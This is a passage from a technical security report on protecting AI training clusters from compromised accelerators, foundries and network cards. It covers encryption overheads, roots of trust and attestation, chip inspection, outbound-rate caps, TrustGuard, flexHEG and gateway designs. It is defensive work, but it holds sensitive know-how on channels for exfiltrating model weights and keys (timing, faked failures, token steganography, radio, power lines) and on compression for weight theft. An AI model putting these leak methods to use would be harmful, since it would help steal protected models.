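Encryption also has drawbacks that don't appear in the timings. The loss of multicast rules out programs that depend on the NVLink switches to copy data. It also rules out in-network reduction inside the rack, because Nvidia's software uses the same functions to reach the adding circuits in those switches. Confidential mode also turns off detailed timing and profiling on the GPU, because an attacker could learn secrets from them. Engineers use those tools to find out why a run is slow, so they would have to tune in an unprotected mode and hope the results carry over.

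The only figures for Vera Rubin come from Nvidia, its manufacturer. *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-unencrypted performance" for the whole rack, which a buyer should test with a training job before relying on it.

### What encryption between servers costs

Asad and Grunseid used a single server, so their figures exclude the scale-out network. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement in 2025 or 2026 for encrypted training traffic between servers, so conclusions about it rely on specifications, information from suppliers and arithmetic.

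If the network card does the encrypting, the overhead should be low. TSS adds a header of 12 to 16 bytes and a 16-byte tag to each packet, and the tag makes an optional 4-byte checksum unnecessary. The net addition to a 4,096-byte packet is less than 1 percent. The card also needs encryption circuits that keep up with the link. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, which also promotes Rambus, describes TSS designs for network cards that run at up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times the speed of the cards in the example cluster. Card makers can license these designs, but a given card may not include one.

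Vera Rubin racks come with Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network cards and BlueField-4 processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports Nvidia's claim that its DOCA software provides end-to-end encryption on these racks at up to 800 gigabits per second. That maximum speed doesn't measure how much encryption slows a training step. The owner should ask which protocol the product uses, whether it covers the direct transfers between GPUs that training depends on, and which chip holds the keys.

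Treating the network card as untrusted slows transfers far more on current hardware. Data sent through the CPU moves at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, while the network card could carry 50. (Elsewhere the same paper gives 3.5 gigabytes per second for transfers to the GPU, and doesn't reconcile the two figures.) An accelerator in the example cluster would need at least 0.19 seconds to send its 1.9 gigabytes of gradients through the CPU, instead of 0.04, and more than half a second at the lower speed. A long step could absorb such a delay once. But each replica fills 28 racks, so weights or activations also have to cross between racks in the middle of the calculation, and the accelerators would have to wait for them.

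The limit comes more from the software than from the cipher. Nvidia's driver uses only one CPU core at a time to encrypt each GPU's traffic, and Asad and Grunseid found that one core can encrypt at most about 14 gigabytes per second. If the driver could divide the work among cores, four cores per GPU could keep up with the network card in one direction, and eight could keep up in both. Until then, an owner who needs protection from the network cards could confine confidential computing to jobs that fit in one server or rack, or arrange the training to minimize traffic between racks.

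## Using independent security chips to check the accelerator

Encryption can't protect traffic if the chips holding the keys are compromised, so an owner needs some evidence that an accelerator is trustworthy before giving it a key. That evidence usually comes from a root of trust, a small component that checks a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) at start-up and holds the device's identity keys. It can be a block of circuits inside the accelerator or a separate chip on the same board. Both kinds can detect altered firmware, but not changes the foundry made to the accelerator's circuits. Even so, a separate chip from another source can restrict what a compromised accelerator can do.

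### From power-on to a signed report

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022. The steps below slightly simplify those in the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*.

1. When the power comes on, a small processor runs code from read-only memory. The factory fixes this code in the circuits, so an attacker can't alter it later, and the vendor can't repair it either.
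2. This code measures the first piece of firmware before starting it. Measuring means computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the firmware changes. The code also checks the vendor's and the owner's signatures. The first piece of firmware then measures the second, and so on.
3. The chip derives a new secret for each stage, starting from a random secret that the factory burned into it. If $s_k$ is the current secret and $h_{k+1}$ is the hash of the next piece of firmware, the next secret is $s_{k+1} = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_k, h_{k+1})$, where HMAC is a one-way function that mixes a secret with other data. Each stage gets a signing key derived from its own secret and can't work out the earlier ones. Altered firmware therefore ends up with a different key.
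4. Each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's key that includes the measurements. The chain of certificates leads back to the manufacturer, which certified the chip's first key at the factory.
5. The verifier, a program on a machine the owner trusts, sends the chip a random number. The chip returns the number with its measurements, signed with its latest key. This reply is the attestation, and the random number stops an attacker from reusing an old one.
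6. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, then compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware. If everything matches, the owner admits the accelerator to the cluster.

Somebody at the factory could copy the secret burned into the chip and impersonate the chip later. Caliptra therefore has room for two 16-byte random values that the owner can burn in after delivery. The chip derives a second identity key from these values, and a thief who knows only the factory secret can't compute that key. This protects against a stolen list of secrets, but not against a trojan that reads the new values inside the chip.

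### Inside the accelerator or beside it

Caliptra sits on the same die (piece of silicon) as the chip it protects, so the same foundry makes both. Google's Titan is a separate low-power microcontroller. According to *Titan hardware chip*, Google fits Titan to servers, network equipment and other data-centre devices. OpenTitan is an open-source design that Google developed with partners, and the chipmaker Nuvoton produces the first version as a separate chip.

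| | Caliptra | Titan | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Inside the protected chip | Separate chip | Separate chip, or a block in a larger one |
| Status in late 2026 | Version 2.1 released, 2.2 in development | In service | First generation shipping, second in development |
| Known deployment | Google's server hardware | Google's data centres | Chromebooks, with Google's data centres to follow |

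It is hard to find out which accelerators contain Caliptra. Microsoft's announcement of the current version, *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), reports broad adoption but names no products. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia for its October sessions but did not name a shipping accelerator that contains Caliptra. A buyer has to ask the vendor which version, if any, a particular chip has.

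Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the Nuvoton chip were on sale. *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*, from lowRISC, the engineering company that coordinates the project, added that deployment in Google's data centres was under way and due later in the year. There seems to have been no public confirmation of the data-centre deployment since. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) describes Google's TPU v5p accelerator as backed by Titan.

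An OpenTitan root of trust isn't necessarily a separate chip. OpenTitan's project timeline includes one by the chip company Rivos based on Darjeeling, the version meant for building into larger chips. Caliptra also reuses some OpenTitan circuits, so a design flaw in those circuits could affect both. Even a separate chip gives little independence if it comes from the foundry that made the accelerator.

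A separate chip is easier to attack on the board, because someone with physical access can put a small device on the wires between the chips and feed the root of trust false data. The Caliptra specification gives this as a reason for putting the root of trust inside the chip, where those wires are much harder to reach. Owners should therefore prefer a built-in root of trust if they mainly fear intruders in the data hall, and a separate one if they mainly fear the foundry. They can also use both, as Google does with Caliptra inside chips and OpenTitan for the Titan chips beside them.

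### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation is good evidence that the reply came from a device the manufacturer certified and that the root of trust recorded the approved firmware, but it provides no evidence that the circuits match the design.

A foundry could add a trojan to the accelerator's arithmetic circuits and leave everything else unchanged. The firmware would still be genuine and its hash correct, so attestation would pass without any forgery. The foundry could also alter a built-in root of trust so that it leaks its keys or reports the approved hash regardless of which firmware is running.

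Caliptra's designers leave the foundry's integration work, physical countermeasures, and attacks that open up the chip out of scope. Their threat list includes the surrounding chip sending manipulated measurements to Caliptra, but it lists no mitigation. In the older of its two modes, Caliptra mostly stores measurements sent by the rest of the chip. In the newer mode, Caliptra itself authorizes the chip's firmware, which protects better against a software attacker but still relies on circuits from the same foundry.

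A separate root of trust can hash the firmware in the board's memory without relying on the accelerator. It can't observe what the accelerator does with that firmware after loading it, so detecting wrong arithmetic requires checking the accelerator's outputs.

Attestation is still worth having because most attackers don't control a foundry. An intruder with stolen administrator credentials might well try to install malicious firmware on thousands of accelerators, and attestation can catch that within minutes.

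### What a separate chip can still control

A separate security chip can **withhold the keys** that the accelerator needs to join the encrypted network and decrypt stored weights, releasing them only after the attestation passes. It can't take back a key that the accelerator already has, so keys should expire quickly. If every accelerator in the example cluster had to renew its keys once an hour, one that failed attestation would lose access within the hour, and the verifiers would handle about 27 attestations per second, which is a small load.

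Some of the industry is moving in the opposite direction. Engineers from Marvell and Altera have proposed making Caliptra the only source of encryption keys for all the circuits on a chip, including the MACsec and memory encryption circuits. This simplifies key management, but if the owner is worried about the foundry, it puts every key on the die they trust least. Such an owner should keep long-lived keys elsewhere and give the accelerator only temporary ones.

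The security chip can also hold the accelerator in reset or cut its power if the board's designer connects it to the accelerator's reset and power controls. Neither firmware nor a trojan on the accelerator can keep it running without power. The owner has to arrange these connections when ordering the boards, because adding them to finished servers would be difficult.

If every board uses the same security chip, a trojan or a bad update in that chip could turn off the whole cluster. One precaution is to wire the board so that a failed security chip prevents accelerators from starting but doesn't stop those already running. The owner would then need a manual switch to stop an accelerator whose security chip has failed.

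The security chip can sit between the accelerator and the memory that stores its firmware, and pass on only versions that the owner has signed. This blocks malicious updates, including those meant to activate a dormant trojan, but it doesn't stop a trojan that is activated by a counter or by a trigger in the training data.

Finally, the security chip can **keep a log** of starts, firmware versions, resets and power use where the accelerator can't alter it. If hundreds of accelerators of the same age reset in the same minute, a reliable log helps the operators tell a common cause from coincidence. The log contains only what the security chip can measure. A small microcontroller can't keep up with the 900 gigabytes per second that a GPU exchanges with its rack, so screening that traffic requires guard devices on the data path.

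### Can anyone inspect the small chip?

Using a security chip to check the accelerator means trusting the security chip instead, and a foundry could also have altered that chip. The usual answer is that a small chip made on an older manufacturing process is simple enough to inspect under a microscope. Two studies of the same four chips allow a fairly direct test of this argument.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared chips with their design files. They couldn't insert trojans into finished chips, so one team secretly changed the files instead, which creates the same mismatch. Of the ten changes per chip, four replaced filler with a logic cell (a small standard circuit) and six replaced one cell with another. A second team ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to search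 for differences.

The second team found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. The three it missed were all on the most advanced chip. Dirt was a surprisingly large problem. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with software that compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The software found all 24 replacements but raised many false alarms on one chip. The table covers only replaced cells.

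| Process | Cells on the chip | Microscope time | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

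The 2023 team did not look for the most similar cells when it chose those 24 changes, so a perfect score against them is less reassuring than it looks. Dorschel and colleagues looked for cells that do different jobs but look the same. They found five pairs with identical via patterns at 28 nanometres, one at 40, none at 65 and one at 90, although several pairs at 65 came close. Most pairs were a cell and its logical opposite, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it.

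Then they used these pairs to design a trojan for Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. In a root of trust, such a change could expose the keys. They worked from design files and the existing images, and did not manufacture a chip. A test that attempted a forbidden operation would detect this simple version, and hiding it behind a trigger would take many more swaps.

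The chip's designers can remedy this by telling their software not to use the nine cell types in the five pairs. Doing so increased the area of the 28-nanometre test design by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. An owner ordering a custom security chip should ask for these cell types to be excluded.

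Photographing a separate security chip to check its logic is manageable. Bryankel gives 1.64 million logic gates for the complete Caliptra subsystem. Gates and cells are different units, but a separate chip with similar logic would be in roughly the same size range as the chips in the table. A large accelerator die measures about 800 square millimetres, while the 28-nanometre chip had a little under one square millimetre to photograph. At the same rate, an accelerator would take over three years on one microscope. Several microscopes could share the work, but the accelerator's much finer features would need sharper images. Neither study went below 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink.

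Inspection destroys the chip, so the owner can only examine samples. A few are enough if the foundry altered the masks, the stencils it uses to print every chip of a type, but detecting a bad batch slipped into the delivery takes more. If 5 percent of the security chips are bad, the owner has to inspect 59 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, since $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$. At 36 hours each, that would occupy one microscope for almost three months. The owner of a frontier cluster could afford this, but it would hardly be routine.

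The owner also needs the layout file to compare with the images. An open-source logic design isn't enough, because the layout includes the manufacturer's own cell shapes. The purchase contract should therefore include access to the layout file.

The case for a small, older chip is therefore strong if an attacker adds or swaps cells, but weaker if a foundry makes subtler changes. Changing a transistor's chemical doping can alter its behaviour without changing its visible shape, and detecting that takes more expensive microscopy. Photographs of the lowest layer also don't show the wiring above it. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom. But an attacker would have to compromise the security chip as well as the accelerator, which means compromising two foundries if the chips are made by different ones.

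### Why the signatures need post-quantum algorithms

Attestation depends on signatures that nobody can forge. Most devices still use elliptic-curve signatures, and a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. An attacker with one could produce valid attestations for a fake device. The vendor's firmware-signing key would be more valuable to the attacker, because one key can sign firmware for every chip of a type.

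A chip bought now keeps the algorithms behind its first signature check and first identity key for its whole working life, because the code for that check is in read-only memory and the factory certifies that key. Choosing secure signature algorithms is therefore also urgent, even though an attacker gains nothing until they can forge signatures, whereas an eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later.

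The risk now comes from mathematical flaws as well as quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The statement names no algorithms and withholds the methods. It says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other companies including Google and Microsoft joined, had backed the US government's call for a faster move.

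A cluster designer can't tell from this whether a given accelerator's elliptic-curve signatures are affected. It is sensible to assume they might be and to avoid buying chips that can sign only with the older algorithms.

Caliptra 2.x supports quantum-resistant cryptography. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* shows that version 2.0 added firmware signatures with ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on secret keys, which matters when a security chip sends keys over a link that somebody may be recording. Version 1.1 can check LMS, an older quantum-resistant signature scheme, but a chip with 1.x circuits can't get the 2.x identity through a software update. OpenTitan's second generation is due to add post-quantum features based on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA. Buyers of the current OpenTitan chip should ask which algorithm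 signs its attestations.

Caliptra 2.1 puts two signatures on each certificate, one elliptic-curve and one ML-DSA. Post-quantum algorithms such as ML-DSA have had less testing, and researchers have already found weaknesses in some candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. If the verifier requires both signatures, an attacker has to break both algorithms. If it accepts either one, breaking the weaker algorithm is enough, so the owner should check this setting before the first accelerator joins the cluster.

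ML-DSA signatures would add little data. At Caliptra's security level, each one takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature, so a round of attestations from all 98,304 accelerators would add less than half a gigabyte. Storage is tighter inside a small security chip. A draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes how to store only the short random seed of each private key and regenerate the full key when the chip needs it.

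## Limiting what a compromised accelerator can send out

An accelerator has to multiply with the weights, and fully homomorphic encryption, which would let it do so without decrypting them, is far too slow for training a large model. The accelerator therefore holds the weights unencrypted. An owner who distrusts the accelerators should assume that a trojan can read the whole model, and should focus on preventing the model from leaving the building. It helps that a cluster used only for training needs to send out very little data, so its outbound link can be slow enough that sending a large model would take a long time.

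### Closing the exits

The most thorough measure is to have no outside connection. Training data can still enter through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an optical version in which the sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser.

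A cluster that looks closed may still have overlooked routes for data to get out. Technicians plug in laptops, management networks let staff restart servers remotely, and broken hardware goes back to the manufacturer. A trojan could in principle store a key in non-volatile memory on its own board, then fake a fault so that the board is returned under warranty. Destroying failed accelerators on site prevents this but forfeits the refund.

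Most owners will want a way to send data out of the cluster, because engineers need to follow the training run and the finished model has to be moved elsewhere. The second measure is therefore to send all outbound traffic through a single guarded point. Guards can carry the finished model out on encrypted drives, so the outbound connection can have far too little bandwidth to transmit it.

The third measure is a cap on how fast data can leave, an idea that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits to Greenblatt (2024). The cap should sit in hardware that no machine in the cluster can reconfigure, such as a link whose clock is too slow to carry more. If there are several exits, it has to cover all of them together. For a model of $M$ bits and a cap of $R$ bits per second, a thief who can compress the weights by a factor $k$ needs a time of

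$$T = \frac{M}{kR}$$

One terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, which gives the following times.

| Cap | 1 TB of weights | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold | One 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 8 seconds | 26 nanoseconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 1 kbit/s | 254 years | 16 years | 2.5 years | 0.26 seconds |

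The compression factors come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress weights much more than a company that has to run the compressed model, because the thief can later repair the damage with extra training. In the paper's main test, a model with 1.5 billion weights shrank to 1.15 bits per weight and lost 1.6 percent on a general-knowledge exam. The repair took about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training. Starting from 16-bit weights, this is a 14-fold saving, slightly less than the 16-fold the paper reports. The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker, because it comes from small models and from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model match the originals. If the terabyte already stores each weight in one byte, the compression factors are half as large.

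A trojan circuit could hardly run this compression on its own, so the last columns mostly apply to an attacker who also controls some software. Basing the cap on those columns is still sensible. If an attacker compresses a terabyte 100-fold, a cap of about 1.3 kbit/s would make stealing it take two years. A training cluster can operate under that cap, since a status report of 100 numbers a minute, at 10 bits each, needs only about 17 bit/s.

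Slowing a theft also gives the owner more time to notice it. If the owner has a probability $p$ of detecting the leak on any given day, a theft lasting $T$ days succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, a 93-day theft succeeds 39 percent of the time and a 6-day theft 94 percent of the time. During training, the weights also keep changing, so a slow leak would mix pieces of many versions unless the thief can freeze a copy somewhere in the cluster.

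Anthropic already limited outbound traffic in May 2025, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. The company found that setting up the limits forced it to learn how data leave its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect intrusions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a hardware-enforced cap on such traffic.

### Checking what passes, and when

The fourth measure is to check the content of what leaves, because a cap limits only the amount. For a training run this check can be simple, with the guard at the exit accepting only a fixed format with a set number of fields and rounding each value to a few digits. This leaves a trojan little room to hide data.

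A cluster that also answers users' questions is much harder to guard, because free text can hide a lot of data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check such text by repeating the calculation on a separate server. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and then draws one at random. A server that knows the random seed can repeat the draw and should nearly always get the same token, so text altered to carry a message stands out. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights from a cluster that sends out roughly a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

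The remaining slack comes from rounding differences between machines. Running the check on identical hardware can remove almost all of it, but a trojan present in both machines could then let altered text pass. An owner who distrusts the foundry should run the check on a different make of accelerator and accept more slack.

Another approach is to shrink the legitimate output so that the cap can be lower. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small model outside the boundary generates ten yes-or-no questions and a large model inside answers them, so only ten bits have to leave. With those answers, the small model solved 7 to 72 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and the large model had got right, depending on the test. But the small model did about as well on several of the tests when it answered its own questions, so the large model's ten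 bits contributed less than those figures suggest.

The fifth measure deals with signals sent outside the packets' contents, which a checker that reads only those contents would miss. A trojan could send a 1 by delaying a packet slightly and a 0 by sending it on time. The guard can prevent this by holding packets in a buffer and releasing a fixed number on a fixed schedule. A malicious transmitter could also signal by varying the colour or polarization of its light. Converting the light to an electrical signal and back removes these variations, because the laser that resends the data reproduces only the ones and zeros.

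### Why a key can still leak

A compromised accelerator can send out a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second at 1 kbit/s, and in 15 seconds even at the 17 bit/s of the status report, so no usable cap on its output rate is low enough to protect a key.

A leaked key is useful only to someone who has the encrypted weights, so the danger depends on whether anyone outside the cluster already has them. They might have an off-site backup, a recording of traffic between two sites, or a drive used to move the finished model out of the cluster. Switches inside the cluster can also record encrypted weights, but these recordings are as large as the weights and have to leave through the same limited outbound connection.

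The most useful rule is to encrypt every copy that leaves the cluster with a key that has never been inside it. A separate device at the exit can encrypt each backup or drive a second time, using a key it generates. Those copies would then stay protected even if a trojan leaked every key the accelerators hold. Giving the accelerators only short-lived keys limits how much future traffic a leaked key exposes, but doesn't protect data that somebody has already recorded.

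If the owner can't avoid using keys from inside the cluster, having a very large number of them makes them slower to steal. With an independent random 32-byte key for every 4,096 bytes of data, the keys for a terabyte fill about 8 gigabytes. Leaking them at 1 kbit/s would take two years, and compression wouldn't shorten that because the keys are random. The keys have to be independent because otherwise a thief could steal one master key and derive the rest.

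### TrustGuard: letting out only verified results

The strictest published design is TrustGuard, from Princeton University. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes how it places a small chip called the Sentry between an untrusted processor and everything outside it. The Sentry lets out only correct results of software that a trusted authority has signed.

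1. The processor runs the program and sends the Sentry a record of what each instruction produced.
2. The Sentry repeats the instructions and compares the results. It can check many at once because it already has the claimed answers. If a program computes $a = b \times c$ and then $d = a + 1$, the processor has to do the steps in order, but the Sentry can take the claimed value of $a$ and check both together. If $a$ is wrong, the first check fails.
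3. Data that the processor reads from memory come with cryptographic tags. The Sentry checks the tags, so neither the processor nor the memory can substitute other data.
4. Outgoing data wait in the Sentry until every check they depend on has passed.

A trojan that tries to send weights in place of the program's real output fails these checks. TrustGuard doesn't cover timing, so the trojan can still send a hidden signal by delaying correct results. It can also stop the processor altogether.

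In simulation, with the Sentry running at half the processor's clock speed, performance fell by 15.2 percent when the link between them carried 16 gigabytes per second and by 14.2 percent at 32. The paper's figure of less than 15 percent therefore depends on the faster link. Energy use rose by 41 percent at these clock speeds, and doubling both speeds raised the performance loss to 28 percent. An earlier simulation in Ghosh's dissertation, *TrustGuard* (2017), showed a loss of 8.5 percent. The Sentry's design took 3,543 lines of code, compared with 15,450 for an open-source processor of the fast, complicated kind it is meant to guard. An owner could plausibly inspect a chip that simple and have it made in a different factory.

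TrustGuard doesn't carry over directly to accelerators. The Sentry can be small because it leaves out the machinery for fetching, predicting and reordering instructions, which makes up much of a fast processor. But it still has to repeat the arithmetic, which is most of the work in an accelerator. A Sentry that repeated all of that arithmetic would be almost another accelerator, and just as hard to trust.

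The bandwidth between a processor and its Sentry is also a problem. A single processor core sent its Sentry an average of 9.2 gigabytes per second. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, over 300 times as much, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Part II* of their series on hardware-enabled guarantees. Zhang and colleagues consider one Sentry per core infeasible even for ordinary multicore processors because of the bandwidth. The Sentries would probably have to share a die with the processor, so they could no longer come from a different foundry. The processor also has to be changed to report its results, and an owner can't make that change to an accelerator already on sale.

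Zhang and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this by letting the untrusted machine do the work and having the Sentry verify only a short program that checks the answer. The check would need to take much less computation than the training calculation.

### The flexHEG interlock: a guard on every accelerator

Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal controls where the data go instead of repeating the arithmetic. It is mainly meant to let AI developers prove to outsiders how they use their chips, but the same hardware could also protect owners from their own chips.

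A small guard processor controls an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions enter and leave the accelerator. The owner doesn't need to know or trust what happens inside the accelerator. Before a job starts, the owner declares which accelerators may exchange data. Each guard looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, creates a session key, and sends each partner an encrypted copy. The interlock then encrypts everything that leaves the accelerator, so a forbidden machine can't read any weights a trojan sends it.

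The interlock would be much less useful for judging content. In sharded training, the accelerators constantly send each other slices of the weights, and a stolen slice looks the same as a legitimate one. The interlock can restrict where an accelerator sends data, but if a permitted destination also connects to the outside, the weights can leave through it, so the cluster still needs a guarded exit.

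Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the interlock, including a block inside the accelerator's die. This placement gives the interlock the best access to data, but it is the worst choice for an owner who distrusts the foundry. A replacement network card is the most promising retrofit, although NVLink traffic inside the rack doesn't pass through it. Such cards therefore effectively guard each rack as a whole, and accelerators within a rack can exchange data freely.

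The owner still has to trust the guard processor and the tamper-proof enclosure around it. Petrie and Aarne suggest an open design that inspectors can compare with scans of random samples. The guard could also be built from FPGAs, whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture, which makes it harder for a foundry to predict what each transistor will do. Another option is to use three guards from different makers and follow the majority, although a single bad guard might then find ways to interfere with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. They count only the arithmetic, and the real overhead is probably higher, since Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 10 to 13 percent in training. No interlock of this kind appears to exist yet, and the one prototype that Petrie and Aarne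 mention measures power use.

### A secure gateway for the whole cluster

Guarding the edge of the cluster takes far fewer devices than guarding every accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that handles all traffic between a data centre and the outside. The gateway is meant for treaties, where an inspector distrusts the data centre's owner, but an owner who distrusts the chips can take the inspector's role.

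An outgoing packet goes through these stages.

1. A device called an active warden overwrites every header field that could hide a message, such as port numbers and the starting values of packet counters. The new values have to be unpredictable, or intruders could hijack connections. Two separate devices therefore each commit to a random number before either reveals it, and the warden uses the combination, which neither device can control.
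2. The warden buffers the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. Another processor computes a hash of the packets' contents, and an auditor stores the hashes.
4. Passive splitters, which are essentially optical fibres fused together, copy the light so that other devices can check what the warden and the hash processor did.
5. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching data. A separate facility repeats the computation to see whether it really produces that output.

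Most of the auditing happens after the data have left. This suits a treaty, because the risk of exposure may deter a government from cheating. It helps an owner much less if the weights have already left the cluster, so an owner would need to hold suspicious traffic until somebody has checked it. The gateway also can't examine encrypted content, so a machine the owner trusts should decrypt the cluster's traffic just before it reaches the gateway.

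Cankaya and colleagues estimate that with a 10-millisecond buffer on a 100 Gbit/s link, a trojan could still send out data by choosing how many small packets to send in each interval, up to about 625,000. That choice carries about 19 bits per interval, or 1.9 kbit/s, which is more than enough to leak a key. The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry far more. Fixing both the number and the order of packets leaves only the opening and closing of connections as a timing signal.

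Text sent to users is the largest remaining channel. Even with checks like those Rinberg and colleagues propose, each token can hide about 0.1 bits of data. A serving cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 Mbit/s, or a terabyte in just over two days. A cluster used only for training doesn't have this channel, because it sends no text to users.

Faked hardware failures leak data more slowly but are harder to prevent. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that they could leak about 1 kbit per day in the treaty setting. In the example cluster, identifying which of the 98,304 accelerators failed conveys almost 17 bits, so 16 faked failures could reveal a 256-bit key to anyone who reads the fault reports. One extra failure a day would hardly stand out in a cluster that expects dozens. At that rate, leaking the key would take 16 days, or somewhat longer because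 the reader has to separate the faked failures from the real ones. Fault reports that leave the building should give a daily total without identifying the chips that failed.

Nobody has tested the gateway in hardware. The Python simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, which is slow for a serving cluster but more than a capped training cluster would use. Cankaya suggests building each tap from several very simple devices with different supply chains and comparing their outputs, to reduce the trust placed in any single chip.

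| Design | What the owner still has to trust | What the owner can distrust | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustGuard | The Sentry and the signed software | Processor, memory, peripherals | Simulation, plus an FPGA prototype of the Sentry |
| flexHEG interlock | Every guard processor, its interlock and its enclosure | The accelerator and the network beyond the guard | Design only |
| Secure gateway | The gateway's chips, or at least one independent checker of them, and the machines that repeat the computation | Accelerators, network cards, switches and CPUs behind the gateway | Design and a software simulation |

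The gateway is the only one of the three that works with today's accelerators without changes to any server. It also prevents a compromised CPU from sending weights out, which neither encryption nor attestation can do.

### Radio and power lines

All of this assumes that data leave only through cables the owner knows about. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys other ways data can leave. In one experiment, ordinary computer memory acted as a radio transmitter and sent 100 kbit/s through 15 centimetres of concrete. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take two and a half years, or about two months with 16-fold compression. In another experiment, software alone sent 1 kbit/s along the power line by varying how hard a processor worked. Both methods need a receiver within range, so guards and a wide perimeter help.

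Power use can unintentionally reveal information. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around a GPU's supply cable to flag at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which the GPU was secretly training, including when there were attempts to disguise the training. An owner could use the same kind of sensor to look for unauthorized work on the accelerators.

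The usual defences are metal enclosures around groups of racks, filters on the power cables and radio jamming inside the enclosure. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks, excluding guards and inspections. The estimate comes from a three-week study and is uncertain, mainly because large power filters are mostly made to order. The proposed setup allows leaks of a few kilobits per second. At that rate, stealing a large model would be very slow, but leaking an encryption key would take a fraction of a second, so even a shielded cluster should never hold the keys to model copies stored elsewhere.

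## Checking the accelerators' results by recomputation and mathematical tests

Attestation and encryption don't reveal an accelerator that has been rigged to return wrong results, so the owner also has to check the arithmetic. Operators of large clusters already do some of this checking, because accelerators also make accidental errors without reporting them.

### How often accelerators make silent mistakes

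*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites public reports that silent data corruption occurred about every one to two weeks during Google's Gemini training and six times in a 54-day run at Meta.

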